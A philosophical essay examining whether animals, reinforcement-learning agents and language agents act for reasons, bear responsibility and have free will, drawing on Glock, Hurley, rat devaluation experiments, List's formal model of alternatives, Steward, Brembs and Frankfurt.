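Glock sets two conditions for action, neither of which involves words. The first is that the same stimulus can lead to different responses, as when a dog learns not to attack strangers. The second is that belief-like and desire-like states can vary independently. A frog that struck at every dark speck, hungry or not, would fail this condition, because a single state would both register the speck and trigger the strike. A pig meets it, because it looks for mud only if it wants to wallow. According to Glock, having a goal of its own and information about how to reach it is enough for the pig to act intentionally and for a reason.

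He then argues that reasons are facts, not mental states. My reason for taking an umbrella is that it is raining, not that I believe it is raining. An animal could therefore be aware of its reasons just by being aware of its surroundings, without knowing anything about its own mind.

Keil doubts that this helps. People say "because it is raining" rather than "because I believe it is raining" since the belief goes without saying. No one takes an umbrella because of rain she hasn't noticed, and Glock allows for this by speaking of facts as the agent sees them. Keil finds that this addition leaves little difference between Glock's view and the older one, which explains actions by beliefs and desires. Keil also holds that reasons are answers to why-questions, and remarks that animals neither ask nor answer them.

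That remark is less damaging than it looks, because someone else can answer for the animal, as long as the answer gives a reason on which the animal acted. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis uses the example of a man who misses a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping explains why he missed it, but it was not a consideration on which he acted. If he sees a doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he is acting on that consideration. An observer can explain a dog's trip to the kitchen by the food in its bowl, but the question is whether the food was also a consideration on which the dog acted.

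Butterfill argues in *Two kinds of purposive action* that many purposive actions occur because they are in fact reasonable ways to achieve some purpose, but not because the agent takes them to be reasonable. In such cases, nature accounts for the action's rationality. Meeting Glock's conditions shows that an animal does more than react, but doesn't clearly show that it takes anything to be reasonable. Niederl and Virányi report that a growing number of philosophers reject what the two call the orthodox view and hold that some animals respond to reasons in the same sense as people do, or in a very similar one.

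### Reasons in one domain but not another

Speakers can take a thought apart and use its parts in different contexts. Susan Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that an animal can have reasons of its own without this ability. She imagines a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, infers that A dominates C, and uses the conclusion to serve various goals. The same monkey might be unable to make the corresponding inference about three trees with different amounts of fruit. It would have reasons in its social life that it could not carry over to foraging. Hurley calls areas like the monkey's social life "islands of practical rationality".

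Hurley sets two conditions for calling the reasons the animal's own. Its ends and means have to combine flexibly, so that it can try a new means to an old end or use an old means for a new end. It also has to be able to make mistakes. A thermostat has a simple form of this flexibility, since it responds differently in different circumstances to reach the same temperature. But nothing about the thermostat determines whether it is pursuing one temperature and making a mistake, or pursuing another and succeeding. Hurley thinks a more complex system can make real mistakes if its history gives its parts a function, as evolution does for animals.

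She admits that she has no decisive argument for this, but she replies to the lingualist that the same puzzle arises for speakers. A person who draws the inference about dominance but not the one about trees may have misapplied a general rule, or he may have correctly followed a narrower rule that covers only social cases. The fact that he has a language does not by itself settle which.

Sarah Boysen's experiments with a chimpanzee called Sheba give Hurley a real example. Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish and Sheba got those in the other, so she would get more by pointing to the smaller amount. She kept pointing to the larger one. Boysen had already taught her the numerals 1 to 4, and when numerals replaced the sweets in the dishes, Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number. When the sweets were put back, she again pointed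 to the larger amount.

Hurley considers whether the sight of sweets was too tempting for Sheba and the numerals just helped her hold back. She cites a later study in which some trials paired a dish of real sweets with a numeral. If temptation were the whole problem, those trials should have been especially hard. Three of the five chimpanzees did as well on them as with two numerals, while the other two performed at chance. This is modest evidence that the numerals gave the animals access to a reason, and Hurley does not rest her case on it. It also gives the lingualist some support, because learned symbols made the difference. But Sheba succeeded without making or defending claims, which is the practice Brandom describes.

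In *Charting control-space*, Sterelny agrees with Hurley that there are many possibilities between reflexes and fully intentional agency, but he doubts that everyday talk of beliefs and intentions is the right way to describe them. Experimenters have been able to proceed without settling that dispute by testing what information an animal's behaviour depends on.

### A test without words

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects and wants the food, or because the lever triggers a habit of pressing. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until the food loses its value. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson therefore devalued the food to test whether the pressing was goal-directed.

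The experimenters trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Then, away from the lever, they let some rats eat the food they had worked for and injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to put them off it. Other rats acquired an aversion to the free food instead. Finally, the experimenters let all the rats press the lever again, but it no longer produced food. The rats that had come to dislike the food they used to work for pressed less than the others.

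The test had to leave out the food, because otherwise the rats could have learned from each unpleasant pellet to press less. Without pellets, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that the food was now bad. The test also needed a comparison group, because any rat will gradually stop pressing a lever that produces nothing.

A small example shows how the two explanations differ. Suppose that pressing a lever delivers sugar, with a value of 1, and pulling a chain delivers grain, with a value of 0.8. One system stores only a value for each action. The other stores each action's outcome and that outcome's current value. Both choose the lever. Illness then lowers the value of sugar to -1 while the systems are away from the lever and the chain.

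| Action | Outcome | Stored action value | Value according to the model of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press lever | Sugar | 1 | -1 |
| Pull chain | Grain | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The system with stored action values still presses the lever, because nothing has changed the 1 attached to pressing. It can only learn by pressing again. Suppose that each press moves the stored value 5 per cent of the way toward the value just received:

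new value = old value + 0.05 × (value received - old value)

If the lever still delivers sugar, its stored value falls to 0.9, then 0.805, then about 0.71, so the system switches to the chain after three presses. If the lever delivers nothing, as in the rats' final test, the value received is 0 and the switch takes five presses. It would take five presses whether or not the system had been ill, so this kind of learning cannot explain a difference between the two groups of rats. The system with a model of outcomes looks up the value of sugar, finds -1 and pulls the chain at once.

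Real rats don't switch as neatly as those in the example. In the 1981 experiment, they pressed less but did not stop. Adams (1982) found that rats reduced their pressing if they had been trained with 100 rewarded presses, but not with 500. The same action can therefore start out goal-directed and become a habit. Hurley also describes a finding from work by Heyes and Dickinson. After illness has put rats off sugar, they immediately become less inclined to approach the place where it arrives, but they keep pressing the lever until they have tasted the sugar again. The neat switch in the example happens only if the new value reaches the part of the system that chooses.

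Approach behaviour fails a different test, because rats keep going to the food tray even when experimenters make the food disappear as they approach. They do press a lever less when pressing stops producing food. Heyes and Dickinson therefore require an intentional action to depend both on the value of the outcome and on information about whether the action produces it. This supports much of Glock and Hurley's position, since the rat's action depends on a fact about the lever and on a goal that can vary independently of that fact. But a rat could pass both tests without regarding the fact as a reason or asking whether it should want sugar.

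### Machines that search ahead

The same distinction exists in reinforcement learning. Engineers call a system model-free if it learns the values of actions directly, and model-based if it uses a model of what its actions lead to. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that model-based systems act for reasons in a modest sense. As Dung presents the argument, such a system chooses actions by representing which states are likely to follow from each one and how valuable those states are. In the example above, if the goal is to get grain, the fact that pulling the chain produces grain is a reason to pull it. A model-based system represents that fact and acts on it, so it acts for a reason.

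Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, counts systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents because their training is sensitive to what their outputs help to bring about. He denies that systems trained by supervised learning, where trainers supply the correct output for each example, are agents. On this view, a maze-running system trained by model-free reinforcement learning could be an agent without meeting his condition for acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) gives a stricter definition, on which the essential property of any agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways.

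Butlin's argument fits Glock's standard well, because the system acts on facts as it represents them. It also fits Hurley's fairly well, because a model-based system can combine the same information with new goals, and its training history may give its states a function, so that it can be wrong about what the chain does. Dung objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, and that reasons have to belong to the system as a whole. When a person reaches for a cup, her brain uses motor representations that she cannot reflect on or consciously experience. If calculating the results of possible movements were enough for acting for reasons, this process would count as an agent with its own reasons.

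The comparison is not quite fair to Butlin. The process that guides the hand is part of a person, and we already credit her with the reason for reaching, which is that she wants a drink. An artificial system that searches ahead may not be part of a larger agent to whom the reasons could belong. But that doesn't show that the reasons belong to the system. Dung requires beliefs in a fairly demanding sense: informational states that can combine with one another and with different motives, have some internal structure, and change in response to new evidence. He finds it conceivable that some current or near-future model-based systems have such beliefs, but he doesn't think that beliefs alone make reasons the system's own.

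Niederl identifies two conditions that philosophers commonly place on acting for a reason. A fact must appear to the agent to favour the action, and the agent must act in light of that fact. The machine's closest equivalent to a fact appearing to favour an action is the higher number beside "pull chain". It ranks the options and controls the choice, which is more than a habit does. But the system cannot question the ranking or consider whether grain is worth pursuing at all. It acts for reasons in Butlin's sense but fails Korsgaard's test because it cannot reflect, not because it lacks words. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) rejects even the modest claim that existing systems act for reasons, including those trained by reinforcement learning. She argues that they have no mental states and therefore cannot act intentionally.

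A traditional chess program searches ahead through thousands of positions, using rules that programmers wrote. Dung, following Butlin, holds that acting on such means-end relations counts toward agency only if the system has learned them. This excludes the program, even though the fact that a move wins the queen is a reason to play it, however the program got that information. The learning requirement makes more sense as a way to decide *whose* reason it is. As with Davidson's missile, the more the builders put in by hand, the easier it is to say that the reasons are theirs.

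It is also hard to run a devaluation test on the maze agent because, after training, it may have nothing that corresponds to tasting the sugar again. An experimenter would need an agent with at least two targets and an input for how much each is currently worth. She could then lower the value of one target and see whether the agent changes course in a maze where it has never met that combination. Changing course would suggest that the agent compares outcomes, while failing to do so would suggest a habit, even if its route is clever.

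### Responsibility and the demand for an answer

A system can act for reasons in this modest sense without deserving blame. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) gives the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts with a purpose, but we don't blame it. On the standard view the paper describes, an agent is responsible only if it can deliberate rationally and understands moral concepts well enough to recognise what morality demands. Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who are responsible for what they do, so a machine could in principle act wrongly without being responsible.

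John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential account of the capacities involved in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask how the process that leads to an action would respond to reasons for acting differently. The process must be *receptive*, which means that a person acting on it regularly recognises such reasons, in a pattern that an outsider could understand. Someone who would skip a concert if the ticket cost 1,000 dollars but not if it cost 2,000 would fail this requirement. At least some of the reasons must be moral. The process must also be *reactive*, which means that recognising a reason can change what the person does. This requirement is much weaker, because it is met if the process would lead the person to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. Fischer and Ravizza can therefore hold a weak-willed person responsible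 when she sees that she should stop but carries on.

A rat that stops pressing a lever for bad sugar is sensitive to a change in its own interests, and a machine that avoids penalties may be too. That doesn't mean either one recognises someone else's pain as a reason to stop. So far, what is missing is moral understanding rather than language. But Fischer and Ravizza also require the process that produces an action to be the agent's own, and they think people make it their own partly by coming to see themselves as fair targets of reactions such as resentment. It is harder to see how a creature could come to see itself this way without understanding what others expect of it and why they object.

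The idea of answerability connects responsibility more closely with language. Angela Smith argues that people are responsible for something if it makes sense, in principle, to ask them to justify it. If I forget a close friend's birthday, she can ask how I could have forgotten, because forgetting may show how little I care. It would make no sense to ask me to justify a headache. On Smith's account, people are answerable for what reflects their judgement, so a man who cannot speak after a stroke is still answerable for what he decided the day before. He understands the demand for justification even if he can't answer it aloud. But many philosophers would say there is no point in making that demand of a creature that could never understand it.

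Michael McKenna, in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), compares holding someone responsible to a conversation. Suppose a man takes a colleague's lunch from the office fridge. His act carries a meaning, since it seems to show how little he cares about her. She replies by blaming him, and he can then apologise, defend himself or offer an excuse. McKenna does not think the first move has to be in words, and the replies don't always have to be either. She could avoid him, and he could buy her another lunch.

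The excuse is hard to make without language. When he says "I thought it was mine", he reports an earlier belief, admits that it was false and asks her to reconsider what his action meant. If campers shout at a bear, it may drop their food, but it cannot tell them that it thought the food was its own. Gestures can convey regret or submission, but excuses often depend on past beliefs, on what would have happened otherwise, or on a rule that both sides accept. A shared system of signs that could express all this would be a public language, or very close to one. The case that language is required is therefore much stronger here than it was for acting for reasons, but it covers only full participation in this exchange, not every form of responsibility.

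Producing the right words is not enough either. A language agent can write a fluent apology for taking the wrong file, just as a child can say sorry without understanding what they did wrong. Under Fischer and Ravizza's test, we would still have to find out whether the process that led the agent to take the file responds to the owner's objection as a reason to leave the file alone.

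## Free will as choice between alternatives

A creature that can never answer for what it has done may still have chosen to do it. List keeps the two matters apart. He thinks that moral responsibility requires moral understanding as well as free will, whereas free will itself is a capacity that helps to explain what an agent does. On his account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

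1. Intentional agency: it can act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action open to it.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The second condition is stricter than some compatibilists would like. When the Church told Martin Luther to renounce his criticisms, he reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett took this to show that a person can act freely without being able to do otherwise. List replies that Luther could have renounced his views, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

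For the third condition, suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. Her intention controls the movement if she would not have raised her arm without that intention, and would have raised it in similar circumstances with the intention. A reflex fails this test because it doesn't depend on an intention. The exact pattern of activity in her brain also fails, since a slightly different pattern could have carried the same intention and raised her arm.

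None of the conditions mentions language, and List finds it plausible that great apes meet all three. Someone who accepts Davidson's argument would say that apes fail the first because they lack beliefs. As List (2012) notes in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith define agency by a "conversational stance" and tie freedom to reasons, so they might treat animals differently.

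List argues for the second condition from the way we explain behaviour. An economist who explains a purchase assumes that the buyer had several options, compared them and took one. Adding an option can change the economist's prediction even if the buyer doesn't take it, which is hard to explain if the buyer could not have taken it. Biologists use the same models for animals. The comparison may be slow and deliberate or fast and instinctive, so List does not require an inner debate in words.

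### A fork in the path

A program that follows fixed rules can do only one thing from any given state, and if determinism is true, the same goes for a chimpanzee or a person. List responds that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system, and he sets this out in a formal model.

A hypothetical creature reaches a fork in a path, with fruit on both branches. Its body contains a counter fixed at a number from 1 to 4. Under the laws of its world, it goes left if the number is even and right if the number is odd. A psychologist records that the creature is hungry, sees fruit on both sides and is standing at the fork. She leaves out the counter, because it has nothing to do with what the creature wants or believes.

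| Counter | Psychologist's description at the fork | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hungry, sees fruit on both sides | Goes right |
| 2 | Hungry, sees fruit on both sides | Goes left |
| 3 | Hungry, sees fruit on both sides | Goes right |
| 4 | Hungry, sees fruit on both sides | Goes left |

In List's model, a history is the whole series of states a world passes through. A world is deterministic if any two possible histories that match up to some moment also match from then on. The creature's physical world is deterministic because its four possible histories have different numbers from the start, so no two ever match and then diverge. The psychologist treats the four physical states at the fork as one. In her terms there are only two histories, which match until the creature reaches the fork and then diverge. The same world is therefore deterministic in physical terms and indeterministic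 in psychological terms.

List counts an action as possible for an agent if it occurs in some history that matches the actual one psychologically up to the moment of choice. Going right is therefore possible for the creature whose counter holds 2, even though its physical state determines that it will go left. The traditional argument against free will infers that only one action is possible for the agent because only one future is physically possible. This inference fails under List's definition.

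### A real ability or a missing detail

The natural objection is that both actions look possible only because the psychologist ignored the counter, since anyone who reads it knows which way the creature will go. List would answer that the openness does not depend on ignorance, because someone who knew the counter's number could still see that the hunger, the fruit and the fork alone do not determine the direction. He also draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argues that "can" always means "can, in view of something". When we ask whether Brutus could have spared Caesar, we mean in view of Brutus's capacities as an agent, not the full physical history of the world.

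This fits ordinary speech, but it doesn't remove an older worry, the consequence argument, which Sekatskaya (2024) describes in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*. The argument combines determinism with the claim that the past and the laws of nature are fixed. The creature with counter 2 could go right only if its counter had held an odd number all along, and nothing it does at the fork can bring that about. According to *No Easy Compatibilism*, some compatibilists respond by denying that the past or the laws are fixed, which many philosophers find unacceptable. List responds differently, but he still has to explain why the creature's abilities should not depend on its counter.

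Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts the formal model but argues that it doesn't address the central issue in the dispute. Decision theorists need only a thin notion of an option to explain why people choose as they do. Those who think determinism rules out free will are worried about whether people have the kind of control that would make blame fair, and the success of decision theory doesn't show that people have it. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, objects to the model itself. He builds a probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List is committed to, and in that model physical determinism makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

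Openness of this kind is also very common. "Someone has tossed the coin" is consistent with both heads and tails, but no one thinks the coin is free. List can exclude the coin because it has no beliefs or intentions. The creature at the fork is a harder case. Its hunger and its view of the fruit are the same whichever way it goes, so they can't explain why it went left. List answers the objection that such choices would be flukes by distinguishing what is possible for an agent from what is rational for it or what it endorses. For example, it was possible for Luther to recant, but he endorsed standing firm.

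That works well when one option is better. If there is fruit only on the left branch, the creature will normally go left because it wants fruit. Going right stays possible as long as some physical state consistent with the same hunger and information would send it there. But a creature that took the empty branch because of such a state would seem to have made a slip, and it is hard to see how the possibility of slipping makes its usual choice any freer.

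An experimenter could look for the same openness in the maze agent by changing details irrelevant to the target, such as the shade of the walls. If these changes sometimes made the agent turn the other way, it would have more than one action open to it in List's sense, but most people would call it unreliable rather than free. List's model shows that determinism need not rule out alternatives at the level of agents, but most of what we value in a free choice seems to come from his third condition.

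List accepts that free will in his sense would be an illusion if the best psychological theory left only one action possible for a given agent in a given situation. He thinks this unlikely, because the genes, upbringing and social background that researchers study generally change only the probability of an action. He does not think free will requires unpredictability. His friends can predict that he will order a drink without alcohol because they know what he likes, but he still chooses it.

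### Whether free will depends on the observer

A chess computer seems to choose between alternatives when it selects a move, but List agrees that it would be counterintuitive to say it has free will. We can also describe the computer as following a rule that determines the next board position from the current one, without mentioning goals or choices, and by some standards this description is simpler. He therefore ascribes free will to a system only when treating it as an agent that chooses is "explanatorily clearly superior" to explaining it without choice. People pass this test, but the chess computer and the thermostat do not. An AI system would also pass if it were so complex that no other kind of explanation was practical.

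The chess computer probably does not fail. A full table of the rule would need an entry for each of more than 10<sup>40</sup> positions. The short version is that the machine makes the move with the highest score, and List concedes in a note that one might think this version keeps the idea of choice. Dennett had already used the chess computer to show that the intentional stance can be the only practical way to predict what something will do.

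What is practical also depends on who is explaining. If researchers learned to read a neural network as easily as an engineer reads a thermostat, the network would appear to lose its free will without changing. List tries to avoid this result by treating a good explanation only as evidence of free will, as he does with agency. On this view, the researchers would have discovered that the network never had free will.

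We then need a sense of "superior" that doesn't depend on the observer's limits. List's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* suggests one with an example. List asks one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and, the next day, asks another to take him to King's Cross. A complete physical account of both journeys would be very complicated and could easily miss what they have in common, namely that each driver understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could miss this if she never used the idea of a goal.

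But the same reasoning applies to the chess computer. Two programs with entirely different code may both move a knight to protect the queen, and a description in terms of goals shows what they have in common. List could exclude such programs by appealing to what is practical for us, or he could make free will independent of the observer, but it is difficult to do both. Formal measures of goal-directedness might make the judgement less subjective.

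### Animals that settle what happens

Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), agrees with List that agency needs an open future. But she thinks that determinism at the physical level would rule it out, so a higher-level description can't rescue it. Her argument concerns animals in general, not just people:

1. If determinism is true, the future is not open.
2. If some animals move themselves, the future is open.
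3. Some animals do move themselves.
4. Therefore, determinism is false.

The second premise depends on what Steward means by moving oneself. A stone rolls because something pushes it, whereas a bird that hops to another branch settles the question of where it will be a moment later. If the state of the universe before the bird hatched had already guaranteed the hop, the bird would have had nothing left to settle. Steward requires only that the bird could have refrained from making that movement at that moment, not that a hungry bird might just as easily ignore its food.

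A compatibilist would reject the second premise and say that the bird settles where it lands if its own perceptions and wants produce the hop, regardless of what caused those perceptions and wants. Steward replies that this describes a series of events inside the bird and leaves out the bird's part in them. The dispute is hard to resolve because both sides can accept every observation of the bird. Steward is more confident that animals act than that determinism is true, though it may seem odd that watching birds could refute a thesis about physics.

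Her view separates animals from machines by whether they settle anything, not by whether they have language. A bird would settle something every time it hopped, while a maze agent running on a deterministic computer would settle nothing, however well it found its way.

### Flies in a white drum

Experiments can partly test whether animals move without an outside cause. Alexander Maye, Björn Brembs and colleagues studied this in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007). They glued fruit flies to small hooks and hung them from a device that measured each fly's attempts to turn left or right. Some flew inside a plain white drum, with nothing to steer by. These flies kept trying to turn, in sudden bursts, although nothing in their surroundings changed.

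The researchers tested whether these turns were just noise in the nervous system. If a fly had the same small chance of turning at every moment, the gaps between turns would follow a known pattern, like the gaps between a Geiger counter's clicks. Instead, turns came in clusters separated by occasional long pauses, with similar clustering over shorter and longer stretches of time. The team also tried to forecast each fly's behaviour from its earlier behaviour, and forecasts were more accurate when the rule could change with what the fly had just been doing than when they used a single linear rule. Maye and colleagues concluded that the flies' brains generate the variation through an unstable nonlinear process, in which small differences quickly grow.

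Such a process can be completely deterministic. Take the rule

next value = 4 × value × (1 − value)

and apply it repeatedly, starting once from 0.3 and once from 0.3001. After one step, both values are about 0.84. After twelve steps, one is about 0.55 and the other about 0.15, although the rule contains no chance at all. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that flies only react to what is around them, but it doesn't show that their future is open in Steward's sense.

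Brembs drew a broader conclusion from these results in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2011). He argues that animals benefit from being hard to predict. For example, the tentacled snake exploits the fast escape reflex that turns fish away from a disturbance. It twitches its body on one side of a fish so that the fish turns toward the snake's mouth. Brembs gives up the traditional idea of a will outside the chain of causes and treats free will as a trait that animals have to different degrees. Animals with this trait must control their behavior as well as vary it. For example, when a hot beam switches on each time a tethered fly tries to turn one way, the fly learns to turn the other.

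The learning matters more than the variation because no turn in the white drum was better or worse than another, so the flies could not show that they turned for a reason. When heat was added, their behaviour came to depend on its effects, which is closer to List's third condition. Whether a fly has anything like beliefs and desires is still open.

Some machines vary their behaviour too. A language model usually assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that this amounts to choice or authorship. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, set the randomness to zero, gave a language model moral dilemmas and claimed that it had a compatibilist kind of free will, partly because it adjusted its choices in response to new information. That is a weak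 basis for the claim, but Porter is right that a compatibilist doesn't need to look for randomness.

### Speech without a fixed stimulus

The strongest reason for connecting freedom with language comes from René Descartes. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined a machine that looked exactly like a human. He thought it might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but could never arrange words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can.

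The linguist Noam Chomsky revived this argument. He holds that ordinary speech has no limit on what it can express and that no identifiable stimulus controls it, yet it suits the situation. In his 1959 review of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, he imagined someone looking at a painting. Skinner might explain the remark "Dutch" as a response to certain features of the picture. But the person could have said instead that the picture clashes with the wallpaper or is hanging too low, and Skinner could name the controlling feature only after hearing the remark. The surroundings therefore don't determine what people say, though their speech isn't random either. Chomsky sums this up by saying that circumstances compel a machine but only incline people to speak as they do.

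*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a 2026 manuscript, applies this idea to language models. It distinguishes productivity, the power to form endless new combinations, from creativity, the use of that power in a way that is appropriate but free of any stimulus. A computer can be productive, since a finite set of rules can generate an unlimited number of sentences. The manuscript denies that language models are creative. A model produces text when, and only when, it receives an input, and its answers suit the situation because people have shaped it to meet their standards. The same is true of language agents, including those that post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. People register and direct these agents, and a timed signal prompts them to keep taking part.

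The comparison isn't quite even, because "input" means everything the model receives but only a single identifiable stimulus for the person, and the manuscript finds no such stimulus. If we counted everything she sees, hears and remembers, it would be much less clear that nothing fixes what she says. The manuscript replies that this only assumes that hidden causes exist. That is a fair answer to someone who claims to know that they do, but not knowing the causes of speech doesn't show that it has none. Waiting for a prompt doesn't rule out choice either. List compares systems that wait for prompts to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

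Even if the argument succeeds, it treats speech as evidence of freedom, not as a condition of it. Chomsky compares Descartes's test to litmus paper, and a liquid can be acidic without being tested. Descartes concluded that animals lack reason, but he admitted in a 1649 letter to Henry More that no one could prove they have no thoughts. Chomsky describes the ordinary use of language as "only one illustration of the general problem of will", so other behavior might illustrate it too. A chimpanzee, for example, might act in a way that suits its situation without any stimulus determining what it does.

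Anyone who claims that free will requires language would have to show that a creature without words can't have alternatives. Language gives a creature more alternatives, but a creature without it can still have some. A person can consider emigrating in ten years' time, while a chimpanzee probably chooses among options much closer at hand.

Language is also weaker evidence of a mind in machines than it was in Descartes's day, when no machine could talk sensibly. A language model trains on an enormous amount of human conversation, which gives us another explanation for its appropriate replies. The maze agent can't take the test because it can't talk, but that isn't evidence either way about whether it makes choices.

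### Language agents and the sceptic

According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela thinks that language agents already have free will because they meet all three of List's conditions. His two examples are Voyager, an agent that uses a large language model to play Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Voyager sets itself goals, breaks them into steps and changes its approach when something fails. Martela argues that we can't understand or predict either agent without supposing that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

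He calls this "functional free will". In the abstract reproduced in Ethical Psychology's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), he distinguishes it from "physical free will", in which intentions would alter chains of physical causes. List dislikes the distinction because it makes functional free will sound second-rate, whereas he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents. List is also more cautious. He aims to say what would count as free will in a machine, not to show that present systems have it.

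Voyager's goals are less its own than Martela's description suggests. Its developers instruct the language model to keep proposing new tasks, so a good explanation of its behaviour has to mention their instructions as well as its plans. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bases part of its criticism of List on Robert Kane's work on origination, the question of whether an agent is the ultimate source of its actions. But Kane's standard is very hard to meet, because people don't choose their first goals either. Language makes Voyager's plans easier to read, but Martela's argument would apply equally well to a drone that planned without words.

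Free-will sceptics would say that Voyager, the chimpanzee and the person are in the same position. Robert Sapolsky argues in *Determined* (2023) that biology and environment, neither of which we control, produce everything we do. According to List, sceptics generally pick something that free will requires, such as alternatives or control by intentions, point out that it isn't among the basic physical features of the world, and conclude that free will doesn't exist. He replies that unemployment isn't among those features either, but economists are right to think it's real.

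The biologist Jerry Coyne calls List's view "frankly dualist" in *Once more* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) and complains that it lacks a convincing account of how free will arises. The label is misleading, because in List's model no psychological difference can exist without a physical one. A stronger sceptical reply is that people do choose among alternatives in List's sense, but that this doesn't make anyone deserve blame. Derk Pereboom defends a view of this kind in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and holds that no one deserves blame even if determinism is false.

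Pereboom argues that we may still detain dangerous people, just as we may quarantine carriers of a serious disease even though they have done nothing wrong. The same reasoning would allow engineers to shut down a dangerous machine without deciding whether it had chosen to do harm.

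## Controlling one's own desires

A smoker who lights a cigarette after promising herself she would stop acts on a desire of her own, and in List's sense she could have done otherwise. She may still feel overpowered by the craving. She lacks control over which of her desires leads to action, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this kind of control central to free will in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). His account is a promising starting point for arguing that freedom requires language, because it says a free creature must have attitudes toward its own desires.

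### Two addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, or to be rid of it. Frankfurt uses a person's "will" to mean the desire that succeeds in producing action, as Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A second-order volition is a second-order desire for a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. This is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

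Frankfurt then compares two addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. The craving is too strong, and he takes the drug. The other addict has the same craving and perhaps a conflicting desire too, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", a creature with no second-order volitions. Both men take the drug, so an observer who saw only that couldn't tell them apart.

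A person acts freely, roughly speaking, when she does what she wants to do. By analogy, Frankfurt holds that her will is free when she has the will she wants. The unwilling addict lacks this freedom and is aware of lacking it. The wanton lacks it too, as Pomona College's course notes explain, because he has no second-order volitions for his will to match. It is not enough for a person's will to match her second-order volition by luck. Frankfurt did not think determinism ruled out this kind of freedom, since earlier causes could determine that someone has the will she wants.

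All nonhuman animals and very young children are wantons on this account. Frankfurt granted that an animal may be free to run in any direction it likes, and that a wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants. A chimpanzee that planned a raid on a food store would still be a wanton if it never cared which of its desires moved it. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes call Frankfurt's refusal to count wantons as persons "a bit stipulative", but his claim about freedom doesn't depend on how we use the word "person". Since many very young children can talk, language is not enough for second-order volitions, though it may still be necessary.

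### From desires to sentences

The strongest argument that it is necessary combines Frankfurt's account with the work of José Luis Bermúdez. In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), Bermúdez credits animals and infants with a good deal of thought, but argues that thinking about thoughts is available only to creatures that take part in a public language. He calls such thinking "intentional ascent" and includes desires about desires in it. The combined argument runs as follows:

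1. A creature has free will only if it has second-order volitions.
2. Having a second-order volition requires thinking about one of one's own desires.
3. A creature can think about a desire, or any other thought, only by holding it in mind in a conscious form that shows how its parts fit together.
4. Only the sentences of a public language provide such a form.
5. Therefore, a creature without a public language does not have free will.

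Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, illustrates the requirement about parts with the thought that the church is to the left of the Chinese restaurant. Someone who has this thought must be able to think other things about the church, and to apply "to the left of" to other pairs of objects. To attribute the thought to her, we need to represent it in a way that separates these abilities. A sentence separates them because it has different words for the church, the restaurant and the relation between them, but a mental picture of the street does not separate them.

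He reaches the claim about public language by elimination. The form must be like language or like an image, and images don't show the structure of a thought. A language of thought would show it, but its sentences are not conscious. That leaves the sentences of a natural language, which people usually rehearse in inner speech but can also speak or write down.

### Whether second-order volitions make the difference

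Gary Watson raised the best-known objection to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order volition is just another desire, so it is not clear why a person's freedom should depend on whether it is satisfied. Suppose a hypnotist had planted the unwilling addict's wish to stop. The wish would still be about his craving, but it would hardly be more his own than the craving was. A third-order desire in favour of the wish would raise the same question. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no question about higher orders remains, but this doesn't explain what gives the commitment its authority.

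Watson thought what matters is whether a desire agrees with what the person values. A squash player who has just lost badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket without thinking there is anything good about it. He can recognize this without having a desire about his desire. If Watson is right, an argument that controlling one's desires requires language would have to show that valuing something requires words, not just that thinking about one's own thoughts does.

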